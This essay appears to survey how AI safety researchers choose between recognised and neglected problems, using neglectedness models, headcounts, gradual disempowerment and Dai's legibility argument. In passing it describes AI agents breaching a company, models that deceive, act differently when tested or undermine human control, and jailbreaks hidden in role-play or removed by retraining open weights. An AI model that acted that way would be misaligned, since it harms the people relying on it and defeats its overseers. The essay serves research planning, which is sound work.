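# Obvious and nonobvious research priorities in AI safety: the case for and against neglected, uncertain work

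## What makes a research problem obvious or nonobvious

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 29 national governments, divides the harms into three groups, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use covers cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable answers to systems that escape human control. Systemic risks include labour market upheaval and loss of human autonomy.

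*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate for 2022 was 400 in total. Some of these people work at AI companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and others at universities, government institutes and nonprofits. The figures are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For example, they include 30 technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, but one reader put the number above 40.

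Philanthropy pays for much of the AI safety work outside companies and governments. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents breached the software company Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience" among its first three programmes. Much of this money depends on the industry that the researchers study. Employees of AI companies give some of it, and Chen (2026) suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that major individual donors also have heavy exposure to AI.

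Few people work on AI safety, so it matters which problems they choose. An obvious priority is a problem that researchers, funders and AI companies already recognise as important and know how to start on. A nonobvious priority is one that most of them overlook, doubt or do not know how to start on. A problem's importance does not depend on which kind it is. For example, making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests, even when users try to trick it, is an obvious priority, while the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over economic and political roles is a nonobvious one.

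### Five properties that come apart

People who call a problem obvious often mean several things at once, and the things do not always go together.

- A problem is recognised when the people concerned agree that it is real and important.
- It is neglected when little effort now goes into it, whatever the reason.
- It is tractable when a given proportional increase in effort would solve a good part of it.
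- Its value is uncertain when work on it might achieve a great deal or nothing, and nobody can say with confidence which.
- It is ambitious when success would remove a large part of the overall danger and not just one piece of it.

AI control shows that a problem can be recognised and still have few people working on it. AI control means methods for getting safe work out of an AI that may be trying to get round its overseers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and one of its four main chapters is on control. Yet the 2025 headcount lists only two organisations under AI control, Redwood with ten people and Luthien with one. The gap is striking even though the headcount understates the effort, since each organisation gets only one label and the chapter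 also covers ordinary monitoring.

Many researchers work on loss of control to AI, even though the payoff is very uncertain. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that two scenarios have motivated most work on existential risk, meaning the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. One is deliberate misuse, and the other is a sudden power grab by a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. But according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

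A problem can remain unsolved even when the science is mature. Casper and Mindermann judge the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature. The obstacles are a lack of standardisation and adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. Another paper may do less good than a common standard that companies follow.

Neglected work isn't always hard to start. One of Kulveit's co-authors later published a list of open questions, *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, and guessed that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. These include at least the smaller parts of a project to find measurable signs that people are losing influence. The same list includes a formal theory of how a civilisation and its members shape each other's goals, which the co-author expects to be extremely hard. Both projects belong to the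 same neglected topic, so ambition seems to vary more by project than by field.

### Obvious to whom?

Much of the current vocabulary comes from Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to debates on AI safety. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to deploy an AI while it remains unsolved. They may well deploy an AI despite an illegible problem, because they do not grasp it. Dai uses the distinction to argue that solving legible problems can bring deployment forward, and acknowledges that the binary simplifies a spectrum.

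Legibility is similar to obviousness but not identical. A problem is legible if the people who decide on deployment can understand it. For it to be an obvious priority, researchers and funders must also recognize it, and there must be a known way to start. Dai expects the two to go together, because a problem that baffles executives will probably baffle researchers and funders too. That is often true, but one commenter on the post called legibility "a two-place word", meaning that a problem is always legible to somebody in particular. Another pointed out that researchers who work on present-day techniques may see many technical problems that executives don't, though Dai regards that kind of work as mostly legible already. People on both sides of this disagreement could accept the advice to work on what decision-makers fail to see and still do quite different research.

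The word "illegible" can also imply importance. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, an interview with Dai, describes illegible problems as "crucially important issues that aren't on almost anyone's radar". This makes every illegible problem important by definition. The two sides disagree about whether overlooked problems matter, so the narrower definition, which leaves out importance, is safer.

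Why would a real problem stay obscure? Commenters on Dai's post proposed four sources, in what one of them called a possibly incomplete set.

A problem may be nonobvious because it affects only future systems, so nobody can observe it today. For example, Dai's list of obscure problems in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) includes the chance that AI-granted power over space colonies will corrupt human values.

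A problem may be nonobvious because it takes long reasoning to grasp, more than a busy minister could follow in a briefing. An example from the same list is the interaction between bargaining and logical uncertainty, roughly how two agents should strike a deal that depends on a mathematical fact neither has yet computed.

People may miss a research problem because they frame the subject wrongly. For example, someone who assumes that economies naturally serve people will not ask what would make economies stop doing so.

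A problem may also be nonobvious because it is politically or emotionally inconvenient. In the discussion of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one commenter had given up on making decision-makers understand anything that it is not profitable for them to understand. A company that sells AI, for example, cannot easily treat lost jobs as a defect in the product. Another commenter replied that company leaders would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and would gladly take a solution to loss of control if they were offered one. If both are right, inconvenience mainly hides harms that fall on people other than the decision-makers.

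Some problems may also stay obscure because they are not real problems. A sceptic in the same discussion argued that the longer a problem circulates without a clear story of how it leads to disaster, the more likely it is that no such story exists. This inference is fair only if people have looked for one. The sceptic partly concedes this by proposing that researchers record how many hours they have spent looking.

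### Resistance to misuse prompts

Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making a weapon. Users respond with jailbreaks, prompts that hide the request inside a story, a role-play or a series of harmless-looking steps. A researcher can collect such prompts, count how often they work, change the training or add a filter, and count again. Even an outsider can run a crude version of this test. For years, a teacher who commented on Dai's post asked Microsoft's Bing image generator, in class, for menthol cigarette advertisements aimed at toddlers. It used to comply but has begun to refuse.

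Some safety problems are very widely recognized. Dai calls refusal to help with terrorism one of the most legible problems for most AI companies. Existing laws and company commitments require risk assessments, and according to Casper and Mindermann, those assessments determine whether firms can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

The problem is still hard. Casper and Mindermann report that AI now beats PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that developers release these capabilities with safeguards that people can consistently circumvent. The problem is harder when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then download the model and retrain it until it no longer refuses. Better refusal training helps much less for these models than for those the company runs on its own servers.

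### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without them. This dependence is so familiar that it is easy to miss. Labour receives about 60% of US output and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but these actions work partly because the systems need human work. A strike, for example, achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers overnight.

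If AI systems come to do most jobs better and more cheaply, a firm that keeps humans in charge of its decisions will fall behind a rival that does not. Wages would shrink as a share of income, and households would have less spending power. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to do what its citizens want. Companies would spend part of their growing wealth on shaping law and public opinion in favour of more automation, which would make them richer still. None of this requires an AI to plot against anyone. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy goes, or, in a harsher version, AI systems might outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford even necessities. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions would not be enough to stop the process, and they admit that nobody has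 a plausible concrete plan for doing so.

Readers disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is an obvious problem. One commenter on Dai's post named the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as someone who finds it obvious, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt as someone who, the commenter believed, considers it a non-issue once alignment works. Mowshowitz's review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, treats it as "Phase 2", in which humanity has solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse but must still find a stable way to keep control of a future full of more capable machines.

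*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a reader who liked much of the paper, makes the fullest sceptical case. The notes argue that because people own the capital, all income flows to human owners if AIs earn no wages. If AIs do earn wages, competition among workers that anyone can copy may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments can tax the rest. In politics, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advice from aligned AI to warn them, and few enough rivals to reach an agreement with. The notes estimate that scenarios in which every human loses influence despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. They also recommend postponing the work, since people can study a slow problem as it unfolds and address it with the help of better AI. The co-author's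 project list records a similar objection, that humanity will have every incentive to solve this anyway, so it "doesn't deserve marginal effort" that could go to other existential risks.

The argument from capital ownership is a strong objection to the claim that everyone loses power. It offers much less reassurance to the majority who own little, and the notes acknowledge that these dynamics point towards significant concentration of economic power. For someone outside the small group in charge, the two outcomes may differ little. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to classify the danger as gradual disempowerment or as concentration of power, which already has its own researchers.

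The case for waiting depends on whether people can see slow change as it happens. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth to mask the shift, and expect AI to give states so much influence over culture that citizens find it harder to organise. The sceptical notes partly concede this. They try to describe the strongest version of the threat, in which there are about 20 AI companies and several rival blocs, AIs flatter their users and serve them slightly badly, and people adopt beliefs that excuse the arrangement. The author found this version more convincing than expected.

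### How a problem's status changes

Problems that are obscure because they lie in the future tend to become less obscure with time. In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues could cite papers from 2022 and 2023 on AI systems that might deceive people before seizing power. At that point this was mostly hypothetical. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice, partly because some models can tell when they are being tested. The sceptic who discussed Dai's list had not noticed many esoteric problems becoming compelling. This one did, though specialists had taken it seriously for years and it was mainly the evidence and the audience that changed.

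Funding can also grow quickly. In August 2023 four donors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies the inner workings of AI models. It has since merged with another organisation, Resolution, which led to a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the funder's largest ever in AI safety, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund was raising money for its own grant programme at the time, and funders pick successes for such appeals, so readers hear little about the small grants that led nowhere.

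Gradual disempowerment has moved part of the way from nonobvious to obvious. It now has a scholarly literature that includes critical papers, such as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which examines two of the gradual scenarios in detail. The International AI Safety Report lists risks to human autonomy among its systemic risks. But the Singapore document, which excludes policy research, sorts its priorities into seven policy areas, from cyber misuse to loss of control, and none of them is the slow erosion of human influence. In the 2025 headcount, the nearest category was "lock-in risk research", with one organisation and two people.

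## What neglect says about the value of one more researcher

If only two people work on a problem, a third might achieve a great deal, or everyone else might have had good reasons to stay away. Attempts to tell these cases apart often begin with a product of three factors, which the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes:

good done per extra researcher = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in effort) × (proportional increase in effort ÷ extra researcher)

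Importance is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per proportional increase in effort, and neglectedness is the proportional increase in effort per extra researcher. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra researcher, which is the marginal value. One more person raises the effort of a team of 10 by 10%, and that of a field of 1,000 by 0.1%. If the two problems matter equally, and the same proportional increase in effort solves the same share of each, the newcomer does 100 times as much good in the team of 10.

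*Against neglectedness*, a critique of the 80,000 Hours framework, points out that the middle terms cancel, so any quantity could replace them, and that the last bracket divides by zero when nobody yet works on a problem. Counting the newcomer fixes the division by zero. The cancelling is more serious, because it makes the formula true whatever the world is like. If each researcher solves the same small share of a problem however many colleagues they have, tractability rises in proportion to the number of researchers, neglectedness falls by the same factor, and their product stays the same. Neglect raises marginal value only if returns diminish, so the argument for neglected work needs a reason to expect diminishing returns.

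### A problem of unknown difficulty

Nobody knows how hard most research problems are. Owen Cotton-Barratt modeled this uncertainty in a series of essays that begins with the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. In his model, each problem has a difficulty D, measured here in researcher-years. D researcher-years of work solve the problem completely, and any less achieves nothing.

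Researchers often don't know D even to within a factor of ten. They may think it as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. Their beliefs are then log-uniform, meaning that probability is spread evenly over the logarithm of D, from D's lowest plausible value, x, to its highest, y. The chance that the next researcher-year succeeds can be derived in three steps.

1. The chance of a solution before total effort reaches z is ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x). Every doubling of effort adds the same amount to this chance.
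2. The slope of that curve at z is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). Before any work begins, this is the chance that the solution will arrive with the researcher-year just after z.
3. Now suppose z researcher-years have gone by without success. The chance of getting that far without a solution was ln(y/z) ÷ ln(y/x). Dividing the second result by this one gives the chance that the next researcher-year succeeds: 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)).

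The lower limit x has dropped out, so only the effort so far and the upper limit matter.

Two hypothetical problems might each need up to 100,000 researcher-years. The crowded one has already received 1,000, so the next researcher-year has a chance of about 1/(1,000 × ln 100), or 0.00022, of solving it. The neglected one has received 10, so the chance is about 1/(10 × ln 10,000), or 0.011, which is 50 times higher. This is half the 100-fold difference in past effort because the neglected problem's difficulty could still lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, compared with two for the crowded one.

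The formula assumes that the problem has a solution. In the comments on the post, Cotton-Barratt advises multiplying by the chance that it does. If the crowded problem has an 80% chance of being real and solvable, the neglected one needs only a 1.6% chance (80% ÷ 50) for work on it to be equally valuable. On these numbers alone, someone who gives gradual disempowerment a 5% chance of being a real and solvable problem should expect to do about three times as much good working on it as on the crowded one.

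The same numbers imply that ten more researcher-years would have about a 7.5% chance of solving the neglected problem outright. Hardly anyone would believe that of gradual disempowerment. The Global Priorities Project post addresses this difficulty using the example of nuclear fusion, which another $100 will obviously not solve today. It argues that work also has value when it brings a later solution closer.

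Cotton-Barratt works this out in a later essay. If the field puts in R researcher-years during the year the solution arrives, one extra researcher-year now brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year. If each year of having the solution is worth B, and the chance of success before effort grows from z to y is p, then an extra researcher-year is worth roughly p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z)), where R is here the current yearly effort. B corresponds to importance, 1/R to neglectedness, and the rest to tractability. He again uses fusion as an example. With $5 billion of spending a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and an even chance of success by the time spending has grown a hundredfold, each extra dollar returns about $22.

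Guesses about how hard a problem might be are usually very poor, but because of the logarithm, a large error in y changes the answer only a little. If the neglected problem could need 10 million researcher-years rather than 100,000, its advantage falls from 50 to 33. Tractability can still make a project a bad choice if the problem is probably impossible or if nobody could solve it soon.

Growth makes more difference, because a fast-growing field does more each year relative to its past work. If the crowded field grows by 10% a year and the neglected one by 40%, they now put in roughly 100 and 4 researcher-years a year. That is a 25-fold difference in effort rather than a 100-fold one, and the logarithm halves it again. The table shows how this and other changes affect the break-even chance.

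| Assumption | Advantage of the neglected problem | Break-even chance that it is real and solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 50 | 1.6% |
| Neglected problem might need 10 million researcher-years | 33 | 2.4% |
| Neglected field grows four times as fast | 12.5 | 6.4% |
| Crowded problem has ten times the stakes | 5 | 16% |
| Faster growth and unequal stakes together | 1.25 | 64% |

So 1.6% is not a general threshold. Two unremarkable changes turn an easy decision into a close one.

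The model also leaves out cases where a problem can only be solved once its field is crowded. In those cases, current neglect adds much less to the value of one more researcher. If solving gradual disempowerment certainly takes at least 1,000 researcher-years, and 100 people will be working on it by the time it is solved, one extra researcher-year now brings the solution forward by less than four days. Dividing by today's four researchers would wrongly suggest three months.

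The model also has no deadline. A solution that arrives after the dangerous systems do may be worth nothing. In that case, an extra researcher-year helps only if the field would otherwise have narrowly missed the deadline, so its value depends on the total effort each problem will have received by then rather than the effort it has received so far.

The model also describes problems that only need to be solved once. Jailbreaks need continuing work because each new AI model needs its safeguards rebuilt and tested. The thousandth researcher-year on jailbreaks is partly routine upkeep, so its value may not have fallen as far as the formula suggests.

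Finally, the model treats researchers as interchangeable. *Against neglectedness* argues that small numbers of people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework allows personal fit to change the value of a cause by a factor of up to 100, which would be enough to cancel the whole advantage in the starting example.

### Whole fields, and returns that do not diminish

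Most fields contain many problems, and progress on each helps. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns in such fields still diminish in roughly the same way. If difficulties are spread evenly across several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to benefits, there are about as many problems of difficulty near 10 as near 100, but those near 100 take ten times the work. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, every tenfold increase in total effort brings about the same benefit, so the value of one more researcher is roughly inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

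The pattern weakens as a field runs out of problems. In one of his examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers work on all of them at once. When total effort doubles from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal value falls by a factor of 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that the simple rule predicts.

*Against neglectedness* describes a case in which returns need not diminish. A vaccine gives almost no benefit until it is finished. If finishing it takes a fixed amount of work, the first hour is worth as much as the last, and neglect is irrelevant. Cotton-Barratt's single problem also gives its benefit only when solved, but the two accounts differ in how much researchers know about the work required. Early and late effort count equally when researchers know roughly how much work a problem needs, but when they have no idea, early effort has better odds because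 the problem may turn out to be easy. Neglect is therefore a better guide for poorly understood problems than for large engineering projects.

Returns can even increase as an effort grows. Early researchers may have to collect data and define terms before anyone can see which questions are easy. An established organisation can take risks that would force a new one to close. A political campaign gains nothing from extra votes until it is near a majority.

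In a competitive market, a firm whose unit costs fall as it grows will expand until they stop falling, so most surviving firms have reached the point of diminishing returns. Research fields face no comparable pressure. Even if more people would make a field more productive, its researchers still have to convince funders of this, and they may fail.

Whether research shows diminishing returns depends on how progress is measured. By the 2010s, doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each doubling also added about a million times as many transistors. Returns per researcher therefore fell steeply when measured by percentage improvement and rose enormously when measured by transistors added. It isn't clear which measure is the better comparison for safety research.

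If returns increase at first, a neglected field can be a bad place to work alone. Suppose it would take 20 people to build a reliable measure of human influence over the economy, and fewer would achieve nothing. The third researcher's work then matters only if 17 more follow. Cotton-Barratt assumes for simplicity that one's own work does not affect other people's funding. He acknowledges that it might, since good work can attract others to a problem or persuade them that it no longer needs their money.

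### When neglect is a bad sign

The main objection to seeking out neglected problems is that other people may have left them alone for good reasons. To see how much this matters, suppose r researchers on a problem do q × ln(r) good, where q combines the problem's importance and tractability. One more researcher then adds about q ÷ r. An outsider can see part of q, but people who know the field may see more.

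If researchers chose problems at random, we could learn nothing about the hidden part of q from r. If two problems then looked equally good, but one had a hundredth as many researchers, adding a researcher to that one would be worth 100 times as much.

Suppose instead that everyone else shares the newcomer's values and knows everything about q. They will move to whichever problem has the highest q ÷ r. Each arrival lowers that figure, so they will keep moving until it is equal everywhere. A field of 1,000 must then have 100 times the q of a field of 10, even if the two look alike from outside. The newcomer would do equal good in either, so knowing which is more neglected doesn't help her choose. Problems with no researchers are worse choices, because if the first person there could do as much good as one more person elsewhere, somebody would already have gone.

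A newcomer who has already allowed for importance and tractability has not answered the objection, which concerns things they can't see and so can't allow for.

Real fields lie between these extremes. If q grows with the square root of the headcount, a problem with a hundredth of the researchers has a tenth of the quality, so the neglected problem keeps a tenfold advantage. The objection also bears on the break-even chance, which is the chance below which the unknown-difficulty model implies a problem isn't worth a researcher's time. That well-informed people say nothing about some problems is a reason to think that some of them fall below it, apart from the general tendency to overestimate speculative projects.

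The objection is therefore strongest when the people neglecting a problem are well informed and like-minded. Grantmakers and researchers who already worry about AI catastrophe fit that description fairly well, so a problem they have examined and dropped deserves suspicion. AI companies fit it less well because they also have products to sell. Most academics have never considered the matter, so their absence is only weak evidence against working on a problem.

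### Neglect for reasons unrelated to value

The remedy is to look for problems that people neglect for reasons unrelated to how good the work would be. Suppose a newcomer can predict which problems other funders will undervalue because those funders care about different things. Neglect caused by this difference in values is not evidence about the hidden part of q, so the advantage of the smaller field returns in full.

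*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) argues that AI safety research overlooks addiction to chatbots and deskilling, the loss of mental abilities that people hand over to AI. The paper reports a keyword search of titles and abstracts from leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only 10 dealt with threats to users' cognitive or mental health. Two of these were about addiction and none about deskilling. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but this one would have to miss a great many for these topics not to be neglected.

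They suggest five causes and say the list rests heavily on their own perception. The causes differ in what they imply for a newcomer.

Company incentives are the clearest reason a topic might be neglected regardless of its value. A firm that profits when people use its chatbot has little reason to encourage them to use it less, however serious a problem addiction is. Industry's influence on academic research has a similar effect. Companies have the money, computing power and talent, so universities tend to study the topics companies choose.

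Companies give priority to risks that the law already covers, such as discrimination. Legislators may have chosen those risks because they are serious, but laws lag behind technology.

The remaining two causes of neglect are reasons to expect that a newcomer would also struggle. First, some harms are less tangible. A violent image is easy to recognise, but damage to someone's concentration may appear only over months of conversations. Second, researchers prefer problems on which they can expect quick progress. If people avoid a problem because it is hard to measure, its neglect is partly a sign of low tractability.

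Gradual disempowerment is neglected for both kinds of reason. Companies that sell automation gain little by studying whether it reduces people's influence. But some readers who share the concerns of Kulveit and colleagues examined the argument and still ranked the problem well below others, as in the sceptical notes. Their judgement is better evidence than the inattention of thousands of others, though it comes from only a few people.

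### Measuring neglect

None of this is much use without an estimate of how much effort each problem receives, and the best-known lists of research priorities do not provide one. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, for example, records what its contributors agree is important. It gives mental health and consumer protection a policy area of their own, though Chalkidis and Søgaard found only a handful of papers on the subject from the year before.

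*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) comes closer to measuring marginal value. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate 105 areas of technical research, 53 did so. They scored an area's importance by whether solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They scored its tractability by whether another $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. An area's "promise" is its average importance score multiplied by its average tractability score, each out of five.

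There is no score for neglectedness, but the definition of tractability partly makes up for that. In the 80,000 Hours formula, tractability concerns a proportional increase in effort. Here it concerns a fixed sum, which is a much larger proportional increase for a small field than for a big one. If respondents took this into account, a separate score would count neglectedness twice.

The survey has a bigger problem with areas that few people know. Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow ranked first, with a promise score of 21.25 out of 25, but that score rests on only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. The survey left 29 areas out of its ranking because fewer than three people had rated them, and some of these may be the most neglected of all. It also excluded governance and social questions, and therefore most of the research on gradual disempowerment.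 Its highest possible score is only 25 times its lowest, so respondents could not have expressed a 50-fold difference in marginal value even if they believed there was one.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, do count existing work. They asked 14 experts to rate the importance of projects in AI security and seven others to rate the effort required. Two researchers then searched public sources for projects already under way. The score for cost-effectiveness is:

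average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The added 1 stands for the new project and avoids dividing by zero. A new project in a field with four existing ones therefore gets credit for a fifth of the value, assuming all five contribute equally.

The rankings by importance and by cost-effectiveness hardly resemble each other. A framework for controlling what AI agents are permitted to do scored 46.00 for importance, one of the highest marks, but only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. A public collection of security documents and training materials scored 8.75 for importance but came first for cost-effectiveness, with 2.29, largely because it would be easy to make. Neglect explains little of the difference between the rankings, because the number of existing efforts influenced the results less than importance or the work required did.

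The count of existing efforts also leaves out confidential work at companies and governments, so a problem can look more neglected than it is. Some of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and specifications for such testing rank near the top for cost-effectiveness. They disclose this, and the think tank RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

Headcounts depend on who counts as a safety researcher, though they seem more direct. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the repeated adjustment towards better behaviour that most companies give their models after initial training. It adds 100 to 200 people who reverse-engineer models and more than 100 who build safeguards against jailbreaks and similar attacks. The headcount in the previous section was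 600 for all technical safety research. By contrast, the review finds about 10 people working on theory for aligning several AIs at once, and three on the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of agents and what it means for them to be aligned.

The review gives a range of 5 to 50 people for AI control, which alone could move a break-even chance from 1.6% to 16%. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. They say they tried to include obscure work but mostly captured "legible work on legible problems".

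This makes it hard to compare the two running examples. More than 100 people work on safeguards, while the earlier headcount found two people working on the closest topic to gradual disempowerment. That suggests a ratio of at least 50 to 1. But the review leaves out indirect risks, and it classifies a paper on using interpretability against gradual disempowerment as interpretability. If 20 people work on gradual disempowerment under other research labels, the ratio could be as low as 5 to 1.

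Another way to measure neglect is to count research agendas instead of people. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to 13 problems that one school of thought considers central. Of these agendas, 29 address the risk that a model's goals will generalise badly to new situations, and 26 address the ability of a superintelligent system to fool its supervisors. Three address the danger that someone else deploys an unsafe system first. None address the possibility that any plan good enough to prevent catastrophe would be too complex for people to understand.

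A zero like that could mean a great opportunity, a problem nobody knows how to approach, or a mistake in the list. The totals also measure effort poorly, since 500 people may work on one agenda and three on another. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, the matches are the reviewers' best guesses about which problems each agenda would affect if it succeeded.

### How well neglect can be forecast

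A newcomer also needs to know whether a field will still be neglected in a few years. In 2020 Andrew Critch, who works on AI's risks to human survival, scored how neglected ten research areas were in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective. The table compares some of his scores with Arb Research's estimates for the most similar agendas in 2025.

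| Area | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 forecast | Nearest agenda in 2025, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 5 | 1 | 0 | Iterative alignment, over 500 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 | Reverse engineering, 100–200 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 5 | 4 | 0 | Theory for aligning multiple AIs, 10 |
| Agent foundations | 9 | 8 | 7 | Learning-theoretic agenda, 3 |

Critch expected all ten areas to become less neglected. Their average neglect score fell from 6.5 for 2015 to 4.6 for 2020, and he forecast 2.8 for 2030. Much of the decline he expected has already happened. Learning from human preferences became a standard way to train chatbots. Interpretability has drawn hundreds of researchers and Coefficient Giving's largest grant in AI safety. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they decide, is still small, as Critch predicted.

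Multi-agent research is harder to judge because the topic can be crowded while its safety side remains neglected. Critch thought companies would fund it heavily because they would want to run large fleets of AI systems. But only about 10 theorists worked on multi-agent safety in 2025, plus 10 to 15 people developing tools, even though respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey rated it highly.

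Commercial demand explains several of the forecasts. Critch gave robustness to changing conditions low scores for neglect because companies cannot sell products that fail outside the laboratory. He expected agent foundations to stay neglected, partly because about half of all progress came from one small institute and academic interest had hardly grown. Someone choosing a problem may therefore predict its future neglect better by asking who would pay to solve it than by counting the people working on it now.

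Critch's list included only topics that already had research groups, so its record is not evidence about problems that nobody had taken up. About four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper, he warned in his discussion of multi-agent systems that machines better at cooperating than people might leave humans "gradually disenfranchised". His table had no separate row for this danger.

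## Whether solving visible problems speeds up deployment

One more researcher on a crowded problem may achieve little. Dai goes further in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, arguing from four premises that work on a legible problem can do harm.

1. Company leaders and policymakers delay deploying an AI while a legible safety problem remains unsolved. One of Dai's commenters called this the halt assumption.
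2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
3. Leaders do not wait for illegible problems, so earlier deployment leaves researchers less time to solve them.
4. Some illegible problems could cause an existential catastrophe if they remain unsolved when powerful AI arrives.

Dai concludes that, for someone concerned with existential risk, work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value", much like work that makes AI more capable. Work on illegible problems does not have this drawback, but Dai mainly advises making them legible. This is almost as good as solving them, because leaders who understand a problem will wait for a solution. Working directly on an illegible problem is less promising because, even if a researcher solved it, companies would be unlikely to build the solution into their products without understanding its purpose.

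The idea came from Dai's puzzling reaction to the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai felt bad, despite having often called for more philosophers to work on AI safety.

Critch had published an argument similar to Dai's in 2020. He rated research on learning human preferences and research on making AI robust to changing conditions each 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to human survival. He argued that companies would use both to deploy AI sooner, which would leave less time to agree on treaties.

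Many readers asked for examples of illegible problems, and Dai answered with *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, which lists four groups. The first is philosophical and includes the foundations of probability, the nature of ethics, and metaphilosophy (the study of what philosophical reasoning is and how it works). The second consists of flaws in popular proposals, such as "provable" safety and corrigibility (the property of an AI that lets people correct it). The third concerns human weaknesses that AI might magnify. For example, Dai thinks much of human morality comes from contests for status, with frightening results. The fourth is strategic and includes the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking precautions, and the need for AI to be good at philosophy before people rely on it for safety research. Another strategic item, the concentration of resources and power in an economy run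 by advanced AI, is close to gradual disempowerment, though the list doesn't use that term.

### A model of the race between two kinds of problem

Suppose legible problems will take 6 years to solve and illegible ones 8, and extra work on the legible ones would cut their time to 5 years. The table shows what the extra work achieves if deployment waits until the legible problems are solved, and what it achieves if competition fixes deployment at year 5 whatever researchers do.

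| Case | Year of deployment | Years deployed with legible problems unsolved | Years deployed with illegible problems unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment waits | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Deployment waits, with extra legible work | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Competition fixes the date | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Competition fixes the date, with extra legible work | 5 | 0 | 3 |

If developers wait to deploy until legible problems are solved, the extra work widens the dangerous gap from two years to three and has no other effect. If competition fixes the deployment date, the same work removes a year of exposure to legible problems and does no harm.

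Nobody knows which case is the real one. Let p be the probability that deployment waits, L the harm from a year of deployment with legible problems unsolved, and H the harm from a year with illegible (hidden) problems unsolved. The expected benefit of the extra legible work is then:

(1 − p) × L − p × H

The net benefit of legible work is zero when p = L ÷ (L + H). If the two kinds of problem are equally harmful, legible work does net harm once the chance of waiting exceeds 50%. That threshold falls to 20% if hidden problems are four times as harmful and rises to 80% if they are a quarter as harmful. Two people could therefore agree about how company leaders behave but disagree about whether to work on jailbreaks, because one of them takes Dai's list more seriously.

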